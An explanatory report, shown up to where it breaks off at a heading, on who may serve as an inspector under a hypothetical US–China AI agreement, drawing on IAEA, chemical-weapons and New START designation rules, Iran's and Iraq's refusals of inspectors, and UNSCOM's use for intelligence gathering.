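# Who may inspect whom: inspector nationality, host vetoes and espionage risk in cross-border AI inspection

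## What is cross-border AI inspection, and why does an inspector's nationality matter?

In a cross-border AI inspection, people from outside a country enter its AI companies and data centres to check whether the country is keeping an agreement on AI development. No two rival states are known to have such an arrangement. But states have decades of experience with comparable inspections of nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile sites, and those have led to disputes over who the inspectors were, separate from the question of where they could go.

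The host state is the state on whose territory an inspection takes place. The relying state uses the result to judge whether the host is keeping the agreement. The inspectorate employs and sends the inspectors. One example is the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In an agreement between two rivals, each would be both a host and a relying state, so each would ask for wide access abroad while guarding its own laboratories.

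### What an inspector would check

Suppose that two states agree to cap the size of a training run, the long computation in which a developer produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data. One common measure of size is the total number of arithmetic operations, and a rough estimate needs only four quantities:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

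Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days if they run at 40 per cent of that speed. An inspector could count the chips, compare the count with purchase and electricity records, and read the scheduling logs to see whether the chips worked on one large run or on hundreds of small jobs. The logs matter most because the chip count is the same in both cases. Little of this requires examining the model itself.

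An agreement might instead require developers to test each model before release, for instance for its usefulness in cyberattacks. The inspector would then need the test records, some proof that the model tested is the model released, and perhaps the chance to repeat a few tests. She would learn where the model is dangerous and where the developer's safeguards fail. She would need more access to check compliance with a ban on some kind of research, such as work on systems that design their successors without human direction. She would have to read code and experiment plans and question the staff, because counting chips can't show whether a company is doing forbidden research.

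Collateral information is anything an inspector learns beyond the facts needed to judge compliance. Developers guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) most closely, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Under rules usually called managed access, a host shields sensitive items but still lets inspectors answer the agreed question. These rules should be easier to write for a chip count than for a search through a research group's files, so a host has more reason to ask who the inspector is when the agreement covers research.

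The relying state has its own reason to care about an inspector's nationality, because loyalty may affect what an AI inspector concludes. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Two inspectors with different loyalties should get the same reading from a chemical detector, but they may well disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

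### Four meanings of "nationality"

A government that objects to an inspector's nationality may be worried about any of four things. The first is her citizenship. The second is her employer, who pays her salary and decides on her promotion. The third is her exposure to pressure, meaning what her home government could do to her, or to family and property within its reach, if she refused a request. The fourth is her access to that government's intelligence services, which could learn what she saw. Those services could also give her information, such as where to look for a data centre they suspect is hidden. A state relying on the inspection would see that as an advantage, while the host would see it as proof of bad faith.

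An engineer with a Canadian passport inspects data centres under a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. By citizenship she is a neutral inspector, a national of neither the host state nor the relying state. But she is on secondment from a Canadian ministry, which still pays her, and Canada shares intelligence with the United States. Her parents also own a factory in China that depends on official permits. A Chinese security officer at a Shanghai site will think about the ministry and the intelligence-sharing, while an American officer at a Texas site will think about the factory. Her passport doesn't show these connections, and they aren't evidence that she has ever leaked information. Her colleague is an American who left the United States twenty years ago, has worked for the inspectorate ever since and has never held a security clearance. China might refuse him on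 citizenship alone, although he is arguably less of a risk to China than she is.

Governments probably use citizenship because a host can check it from a document in a minute. The other three criteria take investigation, and the host may never get a firm answer.

### Three parties have to accept the team

Designation is the procedure that entitles a named person to inspect in a particular state. The host's main power in this procedure is the host veto, the right to refuse a proposed inspector or to withdraw its acceptance later. Iran has used this veto against IAEA inspectors. When deciding whether to accept an inspector, a host considers what information that person could take away.

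The relying state asks whether the team would notice a violation and report it. It may have no say over who enters, but if it doesn't believe a clean report, the inspection has failed in its purpose. The inspectorate needs enough qualified people and some freedom in choosing among them. If it lets one host reject every inspector from a given country, other hosts will ask for the same, and each concession will shrink the pool of usable inspectors.

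These demands conflict in ordinary cases. Officials of the relying state will have that state's trust and probably the necessary skill, but the host will see them as a rival's agents. The host would readily admit a team drawn from its allies, but that team would not convince the relying state. Career international staff from uninvolved countries might be acceptable to both governments, but the inspectorate may not be able to pay enough to recruit them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, already loses expertise because it limits service to seven years.

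States can reduce the number of parties involved through party-on-party inspection, in which they send their own officials to inspect each other. American inspectors, for example, spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory. The state relying on the findings trusts its own inspectors, so the whole difficulty falls on the host, which must admit another state's officials.

### What the arms control record shows

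Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted how often states have chosen each arrangement. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's data. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and sorts them into three inspector models. These are party-on-party, agreement-established (the treaty creates a new organisation) and delegated (the treaty uses the inspectors of an existing organisation).

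Bilateral treaties have the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases and use an organisation's inspectors in 4.9 per cent. Multilateral treaties use an organisation's inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. This may be because two parties can manage mutual inspection, while hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

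The post gives percentages but not the counts behind them. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, only one split reproduces the published rates: 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of which have institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of which do. The bilateral rate would then rest on three cases. Slightly under half of the multilateral mechanisms have institutional inspectors, which the post calls a "strong historical precedent" for using them in a multilateral AI treaty.

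Institutional inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. All ten clauses that forbid interference with "national technical means", a state's own satellites and sensors, occur in bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The states that inspected each other directly had thus also agreed to let each other watch from a distance, and a relying state with good satellites depends less on any one inspector's report.

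The post therefore proposes a purpose-built AI inspectorate. Its institutional model is the OPCW, especially for how it involves industry, and it rejects handing AI to the IAEA. Its technical model is the nuclear test ban organisation, which has 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. The inspectorate would start with continuous monitoring, using electricity-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud computing use and data that companies volunteer. It would then inspect sites when something looked anomalous or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the largest facilities. The proposal also changes challenge inspections, which take place at short notice when one state suspects another of a violation. States tend not to request them when the suspect has a powerful patron, so unusual computing activity would trigger one automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

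An automatic trigger determines when an inspection team goes in, but someone must still decide who is on it. The post doesn't specify who should be on the team and lists professional staffing as future work. It also predicts that inspection protocols will need continuous revision because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

These counts show what treaties provide for, but a provision may go unused for decades or work badly each time. The three models classify inspectors by who sends them, not by citizenship, and an institutional inspectorate may employ citizens of the rival that the host fears. The models also don't record how often hosts refused inspectors. Because treaties average three mechanisms each, the cases are not independent, and a few treaties with many provisions can weigh heavily. The effect of the number of parties is also hard to separate from that of the subject,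 since a missile pact between two nuclear powers differs from a worldwide chemical weapons ban in much more than membership. Finally, the database cannot include agreements that states never signed because they could not settle on acceptable inspectors, and those cases may be the most instructive.

The recommendation also assumes a multilateral treaty, and the post does not address whether US–China relations would permit one. For a two-party agreement, the same figures point towards the two parties inspecting each other.

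### Where the US–China talks stand

At present there are two parties, the United States and China. In September 2026 their governments held a dialogue on AI, the first under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

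No public account of the agenda for the November US-China AI talks mentions inspection. Before the talks, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) named three likely topics in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, after speaking to people close to the talks: a shared grading of risks, rules for notifying incidents, and a wider framework that would bring in more countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange is the closest of these topics to inspection, but each side would describe its own practices without sending anyone to examine the other's.

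Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or how they would apply. Bessent said the two men had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks, but it is unconfirmed whether the two sides met that day. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami,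 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Outside observers expect little more for now. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. If the two governments hesitate over the contents of a warning message, they are unlikely to let a rival's engineers into a data centre soon. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system. An inspector could at least check whether developers had met those requirements.

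The two governments' general statements also suit different kinds of inspectorate. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, which would fit an international body with its own staff. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quoted Trump telling the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Neither remark was about inspectors, so both are weak evidence of a negotiating position. The outside checks that Washington has arranged so far are domestic and voluntary, and the companies will choose their own auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that American companies have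 undertaken to hire external auditors for model safety by 31 December 2026.

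## Can a host state refuse an inspector, and what happens when it does?

Every nuclear, chemical and missile agreement compared below lets a host state refuse a named inspector, and some never require it to give a reason. The agreements differ on how much effort a refusal takes, whether the host can reject an inspector it has already accepted, and what anyone can do about repeated refusals. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to settle these points whichever countries supplied the inspectors.

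### How an IAEA inspector gains the right to enter

The IAEA appoints an inspector to its staff and then separately designates her for each state she may inspect. An inspector designated for Japan may work there for years and have no right to enter Brazil. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), a memorandum by the agency's head, the Director General, drew this distinction. It also recorded a decision by the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, to approve inspectors before the Director General appointed them. Member states therefore screen inspectors collectively before a host state decides whether to accept them.

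For states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the procedure comes from the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, chiefly paragraphs 9 and 85. The Director General writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars. The state has 30 days to answer. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector and must inform the state when he does. If it objects, the IAEA must propose someone else, and the state has another 30 days to answer. A state that took the full 30 days to refuse each of three candidates in a row could keep one post empty for three months without missing a deadline.

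The state can also object to an inspector at any time after accepting her, even years later, and neither paragraph requires it to give a reason. Notices of routine inspections include the inspectors' names and arrive at least 24 hours ahead for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week ahead for most others. A host can therefore learn that a particular inspector is coming and object to her then, and nothing in the two paragraphs would keep her on the team.

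Paragraph 9 has one remedy for a host's repeated refusals. If they would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board, which considers them "with a view to appropriate action". The agreement doesn't define how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate. The 1961 rules plainly left the referral to the Director General's discretion, and under the later model the Board still can't consider the refusals under this clause until he refers them.

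Outside that clause, the Board can call on a state to take a step it considers essential and urgent for verification. If the Board finds that the IAEA can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can issue formal reports under the agency's Statute. Either side can also take a dispute over the agreement's meaning to three arbitrators, whose ruling binds both. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose a chairman. The tribunal could therefore take two months to form, and the inspector would be out of the country during that time.

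The IAEA's rules give better protection at the start of an agreement, when a host could otherwise delay inspections by disputing who the inspectors will be. The IAEA and the state should complete the first designations within 30 days after the agreement enters into force. If that looks impossible, the first inspectors go in on a temporary designation. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, because its first task would probably be to count the chips each side already has, and a delay would give a host time to move some of them.

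Confidentiality rules, as well as the veto, protect the host's secrets. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) forbids staff to disclose what they learn from inspections, except to the Director General and colleagues he authorises. The model agreement bars the agency from passing inspection information to any state, except for what the agency's Board needs to know. A host uses the veto when it doubts that a particular inspector will keep its secrets.

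### When silence counts as consent

The model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA published in 1997 to strengthen its inspections, reversed the effect of a state's silence. Under Article 11, the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the official is designated for that state unless it objects within three months. The period starts seven days after the agency sends the notice by registered mail, so a government can't avoid the deadline by claiming the letter never came.

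Under the protocol, a host state that doesn't reply to a proposed inspector is treated as having accepted them, whereas under the older text its silence holds up the appointment. The host can still refuse without giving reasons, and it can ask for the inspector's withdrawal later. But it must now refuse in writing, which makes repeated refusals easier to document.

In a guide for governments, the IAEA (2014) reported that most states accept proposed inspectors tacitly and write back only to refuse, and that it treats no response as acceptance. It also advised states to accept the people it proposes, since a larger pool makes inspections easier to plan. The guide has no legal force, but it suggests that states usually don't use their veto, and that the refusals described below, which officials chose to make public, are a poor sample of how states usually behave.

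By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force for 144 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. Iran signed it in December 2003 but has not brought it into force, so the older procedure governs its refusals of inspectors. The United States and China both have protocols in force, but nuclear-armed states choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. Their participation is therefore not evidence that either would agree to the rule on silence for AI inspectors.

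### Refusal by visa

A state can accept an inspector and then fail to give her a visa. The model agreement requires the state to grant visas "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. A host that leaves an application pending for two months has arguably broken the agreement, but it has not objected to any inspector, so the IAEA would have trouble presenting the delay to its Board as a repeated refusal.

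Visas can also remove the element of surprise. The model agreement lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections unannounced, but an inspector who needs a new visa for each trip alerts the state when she applies at a consulate. Roger Richter, an American nuclear engineer who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, made this complaint about Iraq in 1981, according to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected*. He told the US Senate that Iraq could also ask an inspector to choose another date, and that the inspector would usually agree in order to avoid friction.

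Article 12 of the Additional Protocol deals with both problems. The state must issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within one month of a request. An inspector who already holds such a visa can arrive without warning. This could matter more for AI than it did for reactors. Richter thought that technicians could remove the evidence of secret plutonium production from a reactor within days. A developer could stop a forbidden training run much faster, and an inspector who had waited a month for a visa would have to rely on whatever logs the developer had kept.

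### The chemical and missile rules

The OPCW's staff send every member state a list of inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the list gives each person's name, nationality, rank, qualifications and professional experience, and a state has 30 days to refuse anyone on it in writing. Anyone it does not refuse in that time becomes an accepted inspector there. Because the names arrive together, a government can easily see how many inspectors come from a rival country, and the OPCW can easily see whether that government has refused all of them. A state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but it must then give its reason in writing. The objection takes effect only 30 days after the OPCW receives it, so it can't keep the inspector out of an inspection due that week.

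Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only specially designated people may carry out challenge inspections, which are searches prompted by suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General picks them from among the routine inspectors, and states receive a separate list under the same procedure. A host can therefore accept an inspector for scheduled visits to a declared factory but refuse her for challenge inspections.

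New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave the host much less freedom. Each party sent its own officials to inspect the other. Once the host had agreed to an inspector, it could object only if it found that the person was under criminal indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by the host, or had broken the conditions for inspections. The other party then had to take the person off its list and, if she was in the host country, recall her promptly, even in the middle of a visit. The clause didn't entitle the host to cancel the inspection itself.

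| Rules | When the host may object | Grounds it needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA model agreement | On receiving the proposal, or at any later time | None | The IAEA proposes someone else; repeated refusals can go to the Board |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Within three months of the notice; it can also request withdrawal later | None | The person can't inspect in that state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list, or at any later time | None within the 30 days; a later objection must state its reason in writing | The person can't inspect in that state; a later objection takes effect 30 days after receipt |
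| New START, after acceptance | Whenever it establishes one of the listed grounds | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of inspection conditions | The other party recalls the person and removes her from its list |

The New START grounds are less strict than they look, because the host itself decides whether they apply. The clause doesn't require a third party to check the evidence before the recall. A government that controls its prosecutors could also create the first ground by indicting an inspector. But it would have to expect the same treatment for its own inspectors, and that threat probably protected inspectors better than the wording did.

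Under the 1991 START treaty, New START's predecessor, a party could object to someone on the list of short-term inspectors only if that person had been indicted, convicted or expelled. But it could reject a monitor, who would be stationed at a site for continuous observation, simply because it found that person unacceptable. The two governments evidently saw more risk in someone who would spend months among a factory's workers. An AI agreement could make the same distinction between an inspector who counts chips for three days and an engineer who is stationed in a developer's research group.

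### Iraq's choice of inspectors before 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and argued that IAEA inspections could not have stopped Iraq from using it to make a bomb. Richter resigned from the IAEA and testified within two weeks. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), he stated that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had conducted every inspection in Iraq since 1976. Iraq had recently approved a French inspector, who had not yet gone. Richter presented this as normal, telling the senators that states could veto inspectors from any country and regularly did so, but he gave no figures.

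He thought the selection affected what inspectors would report. An inspector whom Iraq had accepted would know that an adverse finding could damage her country's relations with Iraq, and would have to take her government's feelings into account. The French inspector would have been in the same position, since France was supplying the reactor and its fuel.

The hearing's appendix contains a written reply, apparently by US officials although its title attributes it to the IAEA. The officials considered collusion between inspectors and a host extremely unlikely, because the inspectors were well motivated and came from a broad mix of countries. The inspectorate as a whole may have fit that description, but the inspectors who had gone to Iraq came from two allied states. A host that can refuse inspectors by nationality can prevent such a mix on its own territory, however varied the inspectorate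 is.

It is hard to judge how much difference this made in Iraq. Richter's main complaints would have applied to inspectors from any country. They could check only the material that Iraq or its supplier had declared, and the laboratories where Iraq might have separated plutonium were outside their remit. The reactor had not yet operated, so it had produced no plutonium. Richter himself had never inspected it, according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*, and the IAEA's Director-General, Sigvard Eklund, maintained that inspectors or the French technicians on site would very probably have detected cheating. The testimony establishes that a host could hand-pick the nationalities of its inspectors for five years, but it is much weaker evidence that the inspectors went easy on Iraq as a result.

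Richter's conduct exposed a gap in the protection that the veto gives a host. Iraq could reject inspectors, but it could not control who worked on its file at the IAEA. About a year before the hearing, Richter had written a report of his concerns about Osirak for the US mission to the agency. According to JTA, he was the only American inspector in the agency's Middle East section. When he offered to read part of the report aloud, Senator John Glenn asked whether it was classified, and Senator Alan Cranston argued that the passage contained only Richter's judgement and no facts. The committee's chairman, Charles Percy, then read out the rule in the IAEA's Statute that forbids staff to disclose confidential information, and asked Richter not to read the passage. Whether or not the report contained confidential information, an American who had never inspected the reactor had been able to send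 his government an assessment of it from his desk in Vienna.

An AI inspectorate would have the same gap if hosts could veto only the inspectors who visit. Analysts who compare electricity records with chip purchases, or who read the inspectors' reports, might learn more than any one inspector. A host that worries about a rival's nationals will want a say over who those analysts are too. If it gets one, the inspectorate loses control over who works at its headquarters as well as who travels.

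Iraq also gained from having a national inside the inspectorate. Testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* described an Iraqi official, a former IAEA inspector, who used his experience there to help outwit later inspectors. The same testimony alleged that the agency's chief inspector in Iraq had earlier helped sell the country equipment that it then diverted. A host would not use its veto to prevent either problem, because in both cases the person's background helped the host. The relying state had reason to object, but the designation rules gave it no individual right to do so.

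### Iran's refusals

Iran's rejections of IAEA inspectors are the best-documented recent uses of the veto. In January 2007 Iran asked the agency to withdraw the designation of 38 inspectors. The exclusions were still in place in September 2010, when IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano urged Iran to reconsider them (Kyodo News, *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors*, 2010).

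By then Iran had objected to two more inspectors, both of whom had recently worked in the country. Its letter reached the IAEA on 10 June 2010, ten days after the agency had issued a report on Iran's nuclear programme, and complained that the inspectors' reporting was incorrect. The IAEA replied in a public notice, *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), that it had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality and that its report was fully accurate. The two inspectors still lost their access.

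Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied that every member state had the right to withdraw designations and that Iran had accepted more than 150 other inspectors. If those 150 are separate from the 40 Iran had excluded, it had turned away about a fifth of the combined total. That was a serious loss, but enough inspectors remained that Soltanieh could plausibly argue inspections could continue.

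The withdrawals of September 2023 showed why such a count can mislead. On 16 September, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi announced that Iran had withdrawn the designation of several inspectors, shortly after removing another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, put the loss at about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The withdrawn inspectors had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Grossi called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

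Grossi did not give the inspectors' nationalities. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, reported that they were French and German in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, but did not name its source. On the Wednesday before the announcement, 62 member states had signed a statement at the Board's meeting accusing Iran of failing to meet its safeguards commitments. France, Germany, Britain and the United States had sponsored the statement, and Tasnim inferred that Iran was responding to it. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, accused the four governments of abusing the Board for political purposes. He cited Article 9 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which has been in force since 15 May 1974 according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

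If Tasnim was right about the nationalities, Iran's reasons for rejecting inspectors had changed since 2010. In 2010 it complained about what two inspectors had written. In 2023 its spokesman complained about what governments had done at IAEA board meetings, and accused none of the inspectors of an error or a leak. International civil servants would have lost their posts in retaliation for their home governments' diplomacy. A Chinese or American inspector of AI companies could expect the same whenever her government imposed new chip export controls or sanctions, however carefully she had behaved.

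The four Western governments replied on 19 September in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023). They demanded that Iran reverse the withdrawals immediately and accused it of deliberately hampering the planning and conduct of inspections. They announced no penalty, but promised to respond once the Director General had reported further on the effects. Grossi asked Iran to reconsider, much as Amano had in 2010. Under Paragraph 9, a Director General can do little else on his own authority. He can't overrule an objection, and if he refers it to the Board, the member states have to agree on what "appropriate action" means.

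The Board would also have had to decide whether the legal test was met. Iran had repeatedly withdrawn designations, and Grossi described a direct and severe effect on the agency's ability to inspect, which comes close to the agreement's language about impeding inspections. But Iran could point to the inspectors it still accepted, and the agreement sets no minimum number and doesn't mention expertise. A host can argue for a long time that its refusals don't yet meet a test this vague.

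Suppose an AI inspectorate has 200 accepted inspectors in a country, 12 of whom can reconstruct a training run from scheduling logs. If the host withdraws its consent for four of those 12, it removes 2 per cent of the inspectors but a third of those who can do the hardest part of the job. Replacing them could be slow because AI developers pay much more than inspectorates do. Any limit on refusals would therefore have to count specialists separately.

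### Should a host have to give reasons?

The main defence of the unexplained veto is that states would not accept inspectors without it. The US officials who answered Richter said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record that the right to accept or reject individuals had been important in gaining acceptance of safeguards, and that the agreements guarded against its excessive use. They were defending a system that their own government supported, and they didn't name a state that would otherwise have stayed out. The claim is still plausible, because Iraq and Iran both used the right, and governments like theirs may well have valued it when they signed.

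Letting a host refuse an inspector without giving a reason also has practical advantages. Its security service may suspect her because of an intercepted call or an informant. If the host had to explain, it could expose the source, invent another reason, or let in someone it believes is a spy. An unexplained refusal spares the inspector a public accusation, which her government would have to deny, and the inspectorate can send someone else. Accusing a named engineer of spying might damage an agreement between Washington and Beijing more than losing her services would.

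The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give its reason when it objects to an inspector it has accepted. New START is stronger evidence against the claim that states insist on being able to reject inspectors at will, because two nuclear rivals agreed not to reject an accepted inspector except on one of four grounds. The treaty entered into force in February 2011, and in February 2021 the parties extended it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The rivals had particular reasons to feel safe accepting this limit, since each had its own inspectors in the other's country and the inspectors' main task was to check weapons that the treaty limited by number. In an AI agreement, the side that believed it was ahead would have more to lose from a visit to its laboratories, and might want a stronger veto than its rival did.

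The argument for limiting the veto is that it puts pressure on the remaining inspectors to avoid disputed findings. After June 2010, any inspector working in Iran knew that a disputed report could end her access. She might still report honestly, but each time she would risk her usefulness to her employer. The host also learns which inspectors find the most, and can use an unexplained veto to remove them. Career staff who depend on the inspectorate for their living are more exposed to this pressure than officials on loan, who can return to a ministry.

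In all the Iranian cases, Iran had already accepted the inspectors. The argument that states won't join without a veto mainly supports letting them screen inspectors before arrival, rather than remove them later. A host that has had 30 days or three months to investigate an inspector, and has then let her work for years, has a weaker claim to remove her without explanation. It needs some way to remove an inspector it later catches spying, but New START's ground for removing inspectors who break inspection conditions would cover that.

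An AI agreement could therefore let a host freely refuse any proposed inspector, treat silence as consent, and require one of a short list of grounds for removing an inspector after acceptance. To protect intelligence sources, the host could give its evidence in confidence to the head of the inspectorate. An inspector who lost her designation for any reason other than misconduct could stay until the host had accepted someone with the same skills. This rule would have reduced the effect of Iran's 2023 withdrawals, because Iran would have had to accept other enrichment specialists before the experienced ones left.

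A government that knew it could not easily remove an inspector later would probably refuse more people at the start, and might refuse every national of a rival state. The agreement would then need to set a minimum number of inspectors that the host must accept in each specialism, and the two sides would have to negotiate that number before knowing how many qualified people would apply. The agreement would also need a deadline for visa decisions, since a host that had lost the right to object could otherwise keep an inspector out by not answering the application.

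## Have inspectors been used to collect intelligence?

The clearest known case is UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its banned missiles. American intelligence services used UNSCOM's access to listen to Iraqi communications. UNSCOM's leaders approved some of this eavesdropping because it helped them look for hidden weapons. According to later press reports, the rest went on without their knowledge and had little to do with weapons inspection.

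### Why UNSCOM depended on governments

Many members of the Security Council expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, which may be why it never built up its own permanent staff. Governments seconded and paid almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM. Even the deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, as he explained in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). Governments also lent equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane that photographed Iraqi sites.

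Secondment gave UNSCOM people with rare skills. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, and a Russian colleague had both helped verify the US–Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, according to a United Nations (1997) record of a briefing by Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then led UNSCOM. But seconded staff still had employers at home. Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, recalled that American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington during a 1991 inspection, and that he put a stop to it.

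UNSCOM inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their data to their governments or the public (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). In January 1999 a senior US official told reporters that Americans on UNSCOM's teams had not reported separately to Washington while they served, but that "afterwards, of course" the government debriefed them. The official did not say what the debriefings covered. If inspectors disclosed what they had found in Iraq, they broke their contracts, but UNSCOM had no power over them once they had returned to their ministries.

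UNSCOM also had its own reasons to want intelligence. Iraq had destroyed weapons and records in secret, and in the mid-1990s it admitted to a programme of concealment and deception. UNSCOM's staff had expected to check Iraq's declarations but ended up running investigations. Iraqi security units often learned where a team was going and moved material before the inspectors arrived. These units also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening for orders to hide a missile would therefore also hear about the president's security, which would be of great interest to a government that wanted him removed from power.

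### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

Ritter suggested the radio interception during a trip to Israel in 1995, according to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. He asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekéus approved the plan in 1996. The inspectors mapped the frequencies that Iraq's security services used and recorded the traffic, then delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

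Some recordings contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming, with instructions to hide things. UNSCOM couldn't act on these warnings because foreign code-breakers had to decode and translate them first. Ekéus still told Lynch that the system had helped UNSCOM counter Iraq's efforts to hide weapons.

The arrangement gave three governments the recordings before UNSCOM knew what was in them. In a September 1996 memo to the director of the CIA, Ekéus complained that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and received none of the data (Gellman 1999, Washington Post, 6 January). Ritter told Lynch that his team would "dump" anything it found about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, but the team could not make intelligence services in three countries do the same with their copies.

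In the spring of 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors, which sent the intercepted traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. US officials said they made the change because Iraq might have harmed an inspector caught with a scanner. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control. Both explanations could be true, since removing the scanners protected the inspectors and left only the Americans with the data.

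The United States now allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the results. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM had no way to check. Some of its officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material. Ritter, who had lost his access, resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of undercutting UNSCOM by withholding intelligence.

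### What the press reported in 1999

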